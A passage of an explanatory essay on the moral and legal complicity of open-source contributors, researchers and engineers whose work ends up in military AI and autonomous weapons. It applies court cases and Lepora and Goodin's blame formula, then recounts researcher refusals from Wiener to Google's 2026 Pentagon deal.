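The Court reasoned the same way in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun makers for helping dealers sell illegally to people who supplied its drug cartels. The judges had little doubt that such sales happened and that the makers knew it. But the makers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not shown that the makers knew which dealers were breaking the law. A contributor whose library goes into somebody else's model, which a weapons firm then adapts, is at a similar distance from the weapon's user.

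The Court contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction it had upheld in 1943. Morphine was an ordinary medicine, but an average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which was at least 300 times as much morphine and more than any honest practice could have used. It also gave him discounts and pressed him to buy more, after the authorities had warned it that doctors were using it as a source for illegal sales.

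These rulings do not clear the social media companies or the gun makers of moral blame. The judges said that a failure to act will rarely count as aiding and abetting, "even if in some sense blameworthy", unless the person had an independent duty to act. They also said that responsible gun makers might well do more to control their distributors. Congress had passed a law specifically to protect gun makers from suits like Mexico's, but that law does not settle whether they are morally to blame.

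Other American statutes are broader. One makes it a crime to give "material support" to a group the government lists as a foreign terrorist organisation, and in 2010 the Supreme Court held that this includes training in peaceful and lawful activities. A maintainer who knowingly trained such a group to use her detector could break that law even if she meant only to help it clear mines.

### Cisco and the question nobody answered

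A case before the Supreme Court in June 2026 might have shown where ordinary supply ends. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned by the Chinese government, accused the American network company Cisco of helping China to find and torture them. The dissenting opinion in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) sets out their allegations, which no court has tested. The plaintiffs say that Cisco designed a surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to identify Falun Gong members online, that it promoted the system in China as useful for the campaign against them, and that engineers in California continued to support and expand it for years.

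*Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) describes a 2008 presentation in which Cisco said its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web.

The Court ruled for Cisco without deciding whether any of this was complicity. It held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which lets victims sue torturers, does not cover people who only help them. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, backed the plaintiffs in court. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026), he objects that the judges could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence. Because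 the ruling concerns only who may sue, a software company can't cite it to show that the company did nothing wrong.

### What separated the guilty from the rest

| Case | Product | What the supplier knew | Special or continuing help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B | Ordinary pesticide | The buyer and, the court found, the killings | Regular deliveries, and training according to one witness | Two convictions, one acquittal |
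| Van Anraat | Industrial chemical | The buyer and its use of poison gas | Sole supplier for about three years | Conviction |
| Direct Sales | Ordinary medicine | The buyer and its absurdly large orders | Discounts and sales pressure | Conviction |
| Twitter | Platform open to almost anyone | That ISIS used it, but not the planned attack | None | Suit dismissed |
| Smith & Wesson | Guns on general sale | That some unidentified dealers broke the law | None | Suit dismissed |
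| Cisco | Custom surveillance system (alleged) | The buyer and its aims (alleged) | Years of support and upgrades (alleged) | Complicity not decided |

How specific the product was does not by itself explain these results. The goods behind all three sets of convictions had innocent uses, while the gun makers won even though their products are weapons. "My library is general-purpose" is therefore a weaker defence than many developers believe. Custom design matters mainly as evidence of what the supplier knew. A developer who builds a function to tell soldiers from civilians by their uniforms would have to wonder who wants it, while one who improves the detection of small objects might not.

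The outcome depended more on whether the supplier knew who was buying. All the convicted suppliers did, and could have stopped selling to that customer without giving up the rest of their trade. A maintainer who publishes code for everyone usually can't cut off a single user. The Twitter case shows that even knowing a user by name may not be enough for legal liability, though a moral critic could reasonably expect more of a company that can close accounts.

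Continuing support is what a contributor can most easily control. If she fixes a fault in the public version, a militia that uses it benefits along with everyone else. If she spends an evening getting the detector to run on the militia's own drone, she may write the same amount of code, but she is now helping one particular recipient and has had time to find out who it is.

Courts disagree most about whether a helper must aim to further the crime. American judges require the helper to want to bring the crime about. Dutch judges convicted van Anraat although he seems to have wanted only the money. In 2013 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted General Momčilo Perišić, who had sent arms and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, because he had not specifically directed his help towards that army's crimes. Less than a year later, in 2014, it ruled in another case that such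 direction was not required.

Moral judgement need not follow the stricter rule. A maintainer who helps a murderous militia because it pays well may not want anyone to die, but she is willing to let villagers die for the money. Someone who shares the militia's aims is worse, though perhaps not by much.

### Can programmers commit war crimes?

Tesch and van Anraat sold goods that other people used to kill. The programmers of an autonomous weapon help determine what it attacks, so some lawyers have asked whether the programmers themselves could be war criminals.

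In *Mind the Gap* (2014), Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack argued that as weapons take over decisions from the soldiers who operate them, developers gain influence over what happens on the battlefield and should get more attention from lawyers. They also identified a problem with timing, because a war crime has to take place in connection with an armed conflict, and a developer may finish her work years before the conflict begins.

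This is less of a problem when judging an accomplice, because international tribunals accept that help can come before the crime. The problem may also be shrinking in practice, because Ukrainian and Russian developers change their software during the war, after seeing how last month's version performed.

Proving the programmer's state of mind is harder. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires a person to intend a result or to know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. It convicts an accomplice only if she helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A programmer who tells a drone to attack civilian buses meets either standard. One who releases a detector with a known error rate may meet neither, although statistics make her position worse than it looks. Suppose the detector mistakes one minibus in ten for an armoured car,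 and its errors are independent. A mistake is unlikely at any one sighting, but the chance of at least one in 50 sightings is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

She can be almost sure that the drone will wrongly target some family if the army uses it often enough, though she can't know which family will die.

Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, deals with this kind of risk in *Are Programmers In or Out of Control?*, which covers autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. She argues that programmers' control begins early in development and can extend to what the machine does in use. In her view, some behaviour is too unpredictable for programmers to answer for, but they may be criminally responsible for harm from risks they could foresee and should have dealt with.

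Bo's argument applies best to the integrator's programmers, who choose the target categories, set the cut-off and can test the detector on minibuses. An upstream contributor does none of this for the finished weapon. The volunteer could measure how often her patch detects a seal, but not how often it would misclassify a family as soldiers, because no one had yet trained the detector to recognise soldiers.

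## How large a share of blame, and what duties remain without it

The volunteer is probably not to blame for the strike on the minibus, because she did not know about the weapon and had no realistic way to find out. Other contributors know more than she did, or do more for a weapons firm, but are still only indirectly involved in the killing. Critics need a way to judge how much blame these contributors deserve for helping with someone else's wrong. They also have to decide what to ask of people like the volunteer, who may deserve none.

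### Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) is the most detailed attempt to grade such blame. It treats complicity as a matter of degree, with a minimum threshold. A person is complicit if she contributes voluntarily and not by accident, and if she knows or should have known both that she is contributing and that what the other person is doing is wrong. "Should have known" covers only what she could have found out.

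Lepora and Goodin argue that a person can be complicit in a wrong without intending to do her part in a shared project, which Kutz required. They point out that a householder who gives money to a Boy Scout troop contributes to its project without joining the troop. On their view, a maintainer who keeps improving her library for everyone, knowing that soldiers use it, is complicit if she also knows, or should know, that it helps some of them commit a wrong.

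Lepora and Goodin call people co-principals when they do more than contribute to a wrong and commit it together. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their book, gives the example of a bank robbery, where the lookout and the getaway driver commit the crime together with the people holding the guns. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short précis of the book, Lepora and Goodin hold that each co-principal bears full responsibility for the outcome.

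For everyone else who contributes, they make blame depend on four factors. The online summary gives the formula in symbols:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame a person deserves for her complicity, and the other letters stand for the four factors:

- BF, the badness factor, is how bad the other person's wrong is.
- RF, the responsibility factor, combines how freely she acted with what she knew, or should have known, about her contribution and about the wrong.
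- CF, the contribution factor, is how much her help mattered.
- SP is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

The badness factor concerns the wrong, not the character of the person who commits it. In an example from Lepora and Goodin, Jim shoots a woman because Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife if he doesn't. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. Similarly, an engineer who hides bad test results from a commander may be more to blame for the strike that follows than the commander who orders it.

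If a person did not act freely, or could not have known that she was contributing or that the act was wrong, RF is zero and so is her blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame. The volunteer's blame is also zero, however useful her patch was. Reed and colleagues left open whether a complete lack of knowledge should cancel a person's share of responsibility or only reduce it. Under this formula, a complete lack of knowledge cancels it.

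Measuring a contribution is more complicated. One part of CF is centrality, which Lepora and Goodin work out from all the ways in which the wrong might have happened. They ask in what proportion of them, weighted by probability, the person's help would have been necessary. Suppose there was a 40% chance of a massacre, made up of a 24% chance by a route that needed a maintainer's bug fix and a 16% chance by routes that did not. The centrality of her fix is

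0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6

Replaceability therefore lowers a contributor's blame but seldom removes it. A marksman in a firing squad can't escape blame by saying that the other three would have killed the prisoner anyway, because their guns might have jammed. A contributor is also less responsible when more choices and accidents lie between the contribution and the wrong.

The result is only *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame before considering what can be said in favour of the act. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid organisations fed and treated refugees in camps run by the forces that had carried it out. Those forces stole aid and used the refugees as human shields. Lepora and Goodin count the organisations as complicit in this abuse, but think it was still right to give medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic.

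### Five contributors to one drone

Suppose a commander sends drones to kill villagers as they flee on foot, and five people's work went into the drones.

The library author wrote free software that does arithmetic on large tables of numbers. Weather forecasters, banks and most vision programs use it.

The dataset creator published street photographs with the pedestrians outlined, so that developers could train cars to avoid them. She has read that armed forces use public vision data, but knows of no particular case.

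The maintainer looks after a free tracking library. She had seen news reports that an army was hunting villagers, and she knew that one firm made attack drones for that army. When an engineer at the firm told her that the tracker lost people who ran under trees, she fixed the fault for him.

The researcher holds a grant from her own country's defence ministry for work on target recognition. She found a better way to pick out people in infrared images and hoped that soldiers would use it against enemy troops. The drone firm, which is in another country, copied the method from her paper. She has never heard of the firm.

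The firm's engineer trained the detector and sets the confidence threshold above which it reports a person. She adjusts the detector after watching footage from the front that shows whom the drones are killing.

| Contributor | Knew she was contributing | Knew of the wrong | How much her help mattered | Shared the commander's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library author | Only that anyone might use her work | No | Very little | No |
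| Dataset creator | Only that some armed force might | No | A little | No |
| Maintainer | Yes | Yes, from the news | A lot | No |
| Researcher | Only that some armed force would | No | Possibly a lot | No, though she had a military purpose |
| Engineer | Yes | Yes, from the footage | A great deal, and repeatedly | Perhaps |

The dataset creator can foresee more harm than the library author can. Her pictures of outlined pedestrians train software to find people, and some of those who want to find people mean them harm, whereas the library does arithmetic, which is not specific to finding people. Neither woman could have known about this massacre, so neither is to blame for it. But if each read that a militia was using her work, the dataset creator would learn that her pictures were helping it find people, while the library author would learn little about what the militia was using her library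 for.

The maintainer's share of blame differs from the dataset creator's because she knew who was asking for the fix, what the firm made and what wrong its customer was committing. Effort is not one of the factors that determine blame, even though the fix may have taken her an hour and the dataset may have taken years.

The maintainer is more to blame for this wrong than the researcher, though many people would expect the opposite, since the maintainer only wanted to fix a bug and the researcher set out to help soldiers find targets. The maintainer knew enough to refuse, whereas the researcher knew nothing of the massacre and wanted her method used against enemy troops, which was not what the commander wanted.

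The order might change if the wrong were different. Suppose the researcher's own country invaded its neighbour, and she kept working because she wanted the invasion to succeed. On McMahan's view of unjust wars, she would then share the wrongdoers' purpose, even if the army shot only at soldiers.

The engineer is closer to the killing than the researcher, and she knows about it. Few decisions lie between her adjustments and the next attack, and she makes new adjustments in response to what the army does. The online summary of Lepora and Goodin classes consultants as co-principals if they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. By that standard, an engineer who tunes the detector to help the commander find villagers takes part in the massacre herself, and the formula no longer applies to her. A threat of dismissal from her manager would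 have reduced her freedom to refuse, but not as much as a threat at gunpoint.

### Where the formula is too precise

Some of these comparisons don't require numbers. If one person ranks at least as high as another on every factor, she is at least as much to blame. The engineer knew at least as much as the maintainer and contributed more, so she is more to blame on any scale.

Numbers become necessary when one person scores higher on knowledge and another on purpose, and then the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Take the maintainer and a researcher who supports an unjust war. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they contributed to equally bad wrongs, that the maintainer scores 0.9 for responsibility, 0.6 for contribution and 0 for shared purpose, and that the researcher scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. If the badness of each wrong is 1, their blame is

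maintainer: (0.9 × 1 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0) = 0.54

researcher: (0.6 × 1 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.48

By this formula, the maintainer is more to blame. But if a critic scores the same wrongs at 0.5 on another scale of badness, the maintainer's blame falls to 0.27 and the researcher's only to 0.39, which reverses their order although neither woman has done anything different. The formula can't rank them until somebody can say how many units of shared purpose equal one unit of badness.

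The formula also gives an odd result when a drone is used only for a just defence. BF is then zero, but an engineer who fully supports that defence still gets a positive score from the second half of the formula, RF × SP. The formula alone does not exclude this case, but Lepora and Goodin's definition of complicity does, because there is no wrong to be complicit in.

It is also unclear how much luck should affect blame. Lepora and Goodin imagine a scientist who sells the same bomb component to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other drops its bomb on thousands of civilians. They consider the second sale worse. But they also hold that a contribution should be judged by what the contributor could have expected at the time. If the scientist could not tell the two governments apart, that principle makes the sales equally bad. The principle is fairer to people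 who publish their work, since they rarely choose their users.

These are objections to treating the formula as a calculation. Lepora and Goodin offer it as a heuristic for making decisions, and it works well as a list of questions. Hugo Slim, a specialist in humanitarian ethics, reviewed the book in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) and found the framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help people think through their predicaments.

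The word "share" can mislead as well, because it suggests a fixed amount of blame that people divide among themselves. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, do divide it. They work out how far a group is to blame for not avoiding a bad outcome, then split the total using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each person adds to the group over every order in which its members could join. In a simplified version, suppose the engineer could have cut the chance of the massacre by 60 percentage points by refusing, the maintainer by 10, and both together by 90. The engineer adds 60 points if she joins first and 80 if she joins second, and the maintainer adds 10 or 30, so their shares are

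engineer: (60 + 80) / 2 = 70

maintainer: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20

This could be a sensible way to divide compensation, but it is less convincing for blame. If any one of ten people could have prevented a murder by refusing to help, each gets a tenth of the blame under this method, yet a murderer does not become less guilty by recruiting nine accomplices.

A single number also doesn't show what a person is to blame for, which Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, call the scope of blame as opposed to its degree. They argue that shared intentions, influence over one another and common knowledge can each make members of a group blameworthy for what the others contributed. The engineer, who plans with her colleagues every day, may therefore be to blame for their work as well as her own, while the maintainer may be seriously to blame for one fix but for nothing else.

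### Military grants and "basic research"

The researcher in the example knew that her work had a military purpose. Real researchers with military funding often describe their work as basic research, meaning research with no particular use in mind. If that is accurate, they are less to blame on Lepora and Goodin's account, because more choices lie between the work and any weapon, and they can foresee less.

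Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), doubt that the description is accurate. They collected U.S. Department of Defense calls for grant applications from 2007 to 2023, used language-processing tools to pick out those about AI, and read them. They conclude that basic and applied research are not separate spheres, and that the distinction works as a "flexible tether" that holds academics and the military together loosely but with real consequences. The calls draw researchers towards military priorities, and the technologies that researchers promise help to shape those priorities.

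Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, read the study as showing that scientists find moral shelter in the category of basic research while still serving a military agenda. Some calls for basic research include in their criteria long-term relationships between university researchers and the department, or the training of students for the defence workforce. An applicant who has promised to train students for defence work can hardly claim later that she didn't know the military had plans for the field.

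The calls are good evidence of what the department wants and what applicants have read, but weaker evidence of what researchers then do. A mathematician may add a paragraph about military relevance and then prove the theorem she would have proved anyway. The study rules out the excuse of never having thought about military use, but it does not show that anyone is complicit in a particular crime.

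Lepora and Goodin distinguish people who help to make a wrongful plan from people who carry out somebody else's. They count both as complicit, including a scientist who does a technical job on a nuclear bomb purely for pay. But a researcher who proposes a new military use to a funder has more influence over what follows than one who responds to a detailed call for proposals, and if the use is wrongful, she bears more of the blame.

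Money may limit how freely researchers choose. According to Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, the potential value of the department's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4,323 million in 2023, about 95% of the federal total. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman cite a near tripling of defence spending on AI over the same period. The larger figure is for potential value, so it may include money that the department never pays out. Neither figure shows how many university researchers have no civilian alternative. A doctoral student whose only funding is military has less choice than a professor who could apply elsewhere, but even the student is much freer than the bank teller.

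### Duties that do not depend on blame

Complicity can create duties. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply Lepora and Goodin's account to fertility doctors whose clinics push unproven extra treatments. They argue that a complicit doctor owes a meaningful response, such as challenging the practice, reducing her own part in it, or at least explaining openly why she stays. Her response helps determine whether she is to blame, all things considered. The maintainer owes the same kind of response after fixing the tracker. The library author and the volunteer are not complicit, so any duties they have must rest on something else.

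The philosopher Iris Marion Young offered an account of responsibility without blame in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), where her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. A shopper who buys a shirt takes part in the market that keeps wages low and factories dangerous, though she has not mistreated anyone. *A bio-psycho-socio-planetary model of health and Iris Marion Young's concept of responsibility*, a paper on medical ethics, explains that Young thought nobody could trace one person's injury to another person's act in such cases, and that the harm is often unintended. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much a person should do depends on her power, how far she benefits, her interest in change, and whether she belongs to a group that can already act together.

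Young did not mean her model to replace blame. A commander who orders a massacre is still guilty in the ordinary way. Her model is a better fit for the arrangement behind the massacre, in which a firm can build a weapon from public work without telling upstream contributors or having anyone check what the weapon does. On her own, a library author has little power over that arrangement, but she may belong to a foundation that supports several libraries and can speak for them.

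Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that if people have a duty to act from now on but nobody may blame them for failing, they can go on failing forever. It seems more reasonable to say that a maintainer who is not to blame today for how firms use her library may be to blame in five years if she has ignored every chance to help change how they use it.

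Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also set blame aside. They argue that AI researchers are "implicated subjects", a term Michael Rothberg, a scholar of literature and memory, uses for people who contribute to or benefit from a regime of domination without controlling it or doing the harm themselves. The U.S. military has funded the field since the 1960s, large technology companies now work with both researchers and armed forces, and researchers gain salaries, grants and status. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia want researchers to admit this, discuss it with students and colleagues, avoid military funding where they can, and organise. They suggest that researchers who cannot avoid such funding look for ways to sabotage their work's contribution to military agendas through collective action. They don't recommend the same actions to everyone, because a tenured professor can take risks that a foreign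 student cannot.

Their evidence is about a whole field and does not show that any one researcher's work reached a weapon. This gap matters less because they are not accusing anyone. But a general disclaimer of blame can be too lenient. "Implicated" is too mild a word for the maintainer in the example, who knew what the army was doing and helped anyway.

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) stays closer to the ordinary idea of responsibility. He argues that people are jointly responsible when each intentionally does her part towards a shared end, knowing that the others are doing theirs. In his example, a soldier reports a man planting a bomb, analysts study the drone's pictures, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for the killing, jointly with the others. He adds that if leaders deploy an autonomous weapon knowing its behaviour is unpredictable, designers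 and manufacturers who also knew this share responsibility for the bad results.

The engineer clearly fits this account. The maintainer fits it if she wanted the drone to work, but is harder to place if she only wanted to be helpful. The library author shares no goal with the army and knew nothing of the risk. Miller also thinks that institutions can close apparent responsibility gaps by creating new roles with duties attached. For example, a firm could make one engineer responsible for testing how the detector handles civilians before each release. Anyone who took the job would have a duty that nobody had before.

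In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Patrick Taylor Smith proposes letting institutions decide who answers for what, and judging them by whether the result is effective and fair. One of his reasons is that no commander can check a machine's reasoning in the middle of a battle, so it is unfair to leave the whole burden with the commander. He also separates the ways of holding people to account. For the same strike, a company might pay compensation, an officer might lose a promotion, and someone else might face a criminal charge.

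To divide blame fairly, Smith adapts John Rawls's veil of ignorance and asks which rules people would choose if they did not know what position they would hold in the system. Someone who might become either a defence executive or a young lieutenant would not choose rules that let the executive escape blame. Smith has seen how far some people upstream escape it. He describes defence consultants testing tactics in simulations that contain no civilians, and says these simulations affect what equipment soldiers get.

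The positions he lists all belong to the people who decide on, build, buy and use weapons, not to the family in the minibus. If the person behind the veil might also turn out to be a passenger, she would probably demand stricter testing, and compensation that did not depend on proving anyone's fault.

None of these writers discusses all five contributors, so the table below extends their principles.

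| Contributor | Young | Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia | Miller | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library author | Support joint action by software projects | Recognise any benefit she gets from military demand | Nothing, unless she takes on a role with duties | Little or nothing |
| Dataset creator | Work with other creators to make uses traceable | Raise military uses with colleagues and students | Nothing for this massacre | Perhaps a duty to document the dataset |
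| Maintainer | Organise other maintainers | Stop helping the firm | Answer for the result if she shared the firm's aim | Follow a project rule on requests from weapons firms |
| Researcher | Press her university and funder for conditions | Look for civilian funding | Report known risks to the funder | Answer to her university or funder for hidden faults |
| Engineer | Organise with colleagues | Refuse or protest, with others if possible | Answer for the killings jointly with the army | Face discipline, while the firm pays compensation |

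### Objections to spreading duties so widely

A duty that thousands of people share may bind none of them in particular. If every contributor to a library ought to help reform the trade in weapons, each can wait for somebody else, and no critic can say who has failed. Lepora and Goodin's example of a drowning swimmer suggests an answer. On a crowded beach, every competent swimmer who does nothing may be to blame, but the lifeguard is more to blame because rescue is her job. Miller and Smith would give named people definite tasks, so that they have a specific responsibility as the lifeguard does. That works inside a firm, a university or a well-organised software project, but it does little for code whose only author left years ago, where the general duty may amount to almost nothing.

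Wide duties could also penalise open science. A company that keeps its detector secret attracts few questions about what others might do with it, while a volunteer who publishes hers could face demands to document it, watch for misuse and answer journalists. If she gave up, the rangers would lose their detector, drivers might lose software that spots pedestrians, and outsiders could no longer inspect the code for faults. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, someone who might turn out to be the volunteer, a pedestrian or a passenger in the minibus would probably accept duties that take a volunteer an hour, such as listing the objects her detector confuses, and reject duties that would drive her away. The same person would ask far more of a company that sells to armed forces.

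The third difficulty is that some contributors think arming a defender is right. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia regard killing a human being as a profound and unrepairable harm, and advise researchers to refuse military collaborations. A Ukrainian researcher could agree about the harm and still believe that refusing to help her country's army would allow a worse one.

Miller's policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025) shows how hard it is to set a general rule. Miller accepts that an autonomous weapon with a small warhead might well be justified against enemy combatants in a defence like Ukraine's, but later assumes that lethal weapons which no human can override are unacceptable.

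A duty to stay out of military work therefore can't bind everyone, because it rests on a view of war that many reasonable people reject. The duties to find out how an army uses one's work and to report faults that endanger civilians don't depend on that view. The Ukrainian researcher has as much reason as a pacifist to want a detector that can tell a family's minibus from an armoured car, and she is more likely to have footage to test it with.

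## Refusal by engineers, maintainers and dataset creators

Some contributors don't want their work in weapons at all, or not in the weapons of a particular army. An employee can refuse to do the next piece of work, a maintainer can refuse to help certain users of her library, and a dataset creator can take her pictures off the internet. Some of these refusals are much easier to get around than others. A refusal can also only partly succeed, for instance if it ends one company's contract but another company takes over the work.

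### Refusing to do the work

In January 1947, *The Atlantic Monthly* published "A Scientist Rebels", a letter by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. A researcher at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a paper he wrote during the war, to use in work on guided missiles. Wiener refused. He thought the makers of the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted with it, and that the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He added that he did not expect to publish future work that militarists could use to do damage.

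Wiener called his refusal a protest "pro forma" because he knew the company could find the old paper with enough effort. The researcher probably wanted Wiener's report on predicting signals, which was publicly sold as a book from 1949. His promise about future work was harder to get round, because that work was not yet written. The refusal also let him raise the question in public.

Joseph Redmon, who started the YOLO family of detectors, wrote the technical paper *YOLOv3* (2018) with Ali Farhadi. It ends with the question of what people will do with such detectors. Redmon hoped that most users were doing harmless things like counting zebras in a national park, but he noted that the military was among the main funders of vision research. He disclosed in a footnote that the U.S. Office of Naval Research and Google funded him. In February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer-vision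 research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy.

Other people released YOLOv4 two months later. One of them, Alexey Bochkovskiy, already maintained his own copy of Redmon's code, which Redmon had published with almost no conditions. The company Ultralytics followed with YOLOv5 in June 2020. Voron, the Ukrainian target detector, uses an Ultralytics version of YOLO.

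Redmon's refusal probably delayed a weapons firm very little. About 18 months passed between the first and second versions of YOLO, 16 between the second and third, and 24 between the third and fourth. If the fourth would otherwise have come as quickly as the third, his departure delayed it by at most about eight months. Developers did not have to wait for it, since Google researchers published a rival detector, EfficientDet, in November 2019.

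### Project Maven

Employees have more leverage when many of them refuse together. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

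Google mainly gave up the contract. It had told reporters that it was supplying open-source software from TensorFlow, its machine learning framework, to help recognise objects in the footage. TensorFlow stayed free for anyone to download, so the Pentagon and its next supplier could go on using it, but without the help of Google's engineers.

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over Google's work on Maven. The change of supplier may have delayed the Pentagon by some months, but Maven still became far larger than it was under Google. It has grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

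Engineers who objected to Project Maven may still have been right to insist that their own company leave the project. The petitioners asked for that and for a policy against building "warfare technology", and they got both, though the policy did not last.

### How many researchers say they would refuse

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known survey on this question, conducted the year after the Maven protest. The team emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions between 16 September and 13 October 2019.

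Of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 58% strongly opposed other researchers in their country working on them. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. So most respondents were not against all military work. Google's decision to leave Project Maven was supported by 59% and opposed by 9%.

Among survey respondents who opposed working on such weapons, three quarters said they would avoid the project themselves if their own organisation took it on, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign. Those who would resign or threaten to do so made up 31% of all respondents, which implies that about 74% of all respondents (0.31 / 0.42) opposed the work at least somewhat.

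It is easier to say this in a survey than to do it. Threatening to resign is also much less costly than resigning, and the survey combined the two. The people who replied were more likely to work at universities than those who did not, and university researchers are less likely to have an employer that takes on a weapons contract. If nobody who ignored the email would have resigned or threatened to, the true share among all 3,030 would be

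0.31 × 0.17 ≈ 5%

The survey also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which may have made some researchers more willing to work on weapons. It is good evidence that opposition was widespread in 2019, but it is little help in estimating how many people would give up a salary today.

### Google's Pentagon agreement in 2026

In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons from its published principles. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the contract states that nobody should use the system for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Reuters could not verify the terms, though a source confirmed the "all lawful use" terms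 to the news site Axios. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to human oversight of autonomous weapons.

More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal before Google agreed to it, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Four times as many had signed the Maven petition, when the company was roughly half the size. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why staff had lost leverage. Layoffs had made protest riskier. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Google could also point to rivals that had accepted the same terms, and to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic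 a supply-chain risk for refusing them.

Nolan also spoke to a DeepMind researcher who said that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. So for now, the work of DeepMind's staff is more likely to help an army plan attacks or choose targets than to steer a weapon. The researcher worried that the contract would set a precedent for later systems.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal and resigned after it. In his essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it might listen if about ten people it could hardly replace were ready to leave. The delay calculation for rare skills supports his guess.

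Turner therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean and sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, which experts in military and surveillance law had praised. Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, but Turner does not think Dean used his position to stop Google's own deal. If Turner is right, the events of 2026 did not test his theory, because the person with the most leverage did not use it. Dean left Google later in the summer, and Turner says no public information links his departure to the Pentagon.

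Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on sending power through the electrical grid more efficiently. Like the volunteer who wrote a patch for rangers, she began with a peaceful problem. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped work the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She also objected to Google's contract with Israel. An employee named Kalinowski had resigned in March from OpenAI, which also had an agreement with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public (2026).

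None of these resignations ended a contract, but Liguori's might help the next person who refuses. She published DeepMind's employment agreement, which bans researchers for life from disparaging the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now looking to change that clause, including in existing contracts.

Google has withdrawn from one military project more directly related to autonomous weapons, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It had advanced in the contest before withdrawing on 11 February 2026. The company officially cited a lack of resources, but the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). This suggests that people inside the company could still affect a project,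 at least when its purpose was obvious. However, xAI, Palantir and OpenAI had also advanced, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, so the Pentagon could continue without Google.

### The DeepMind union and the right to refuse

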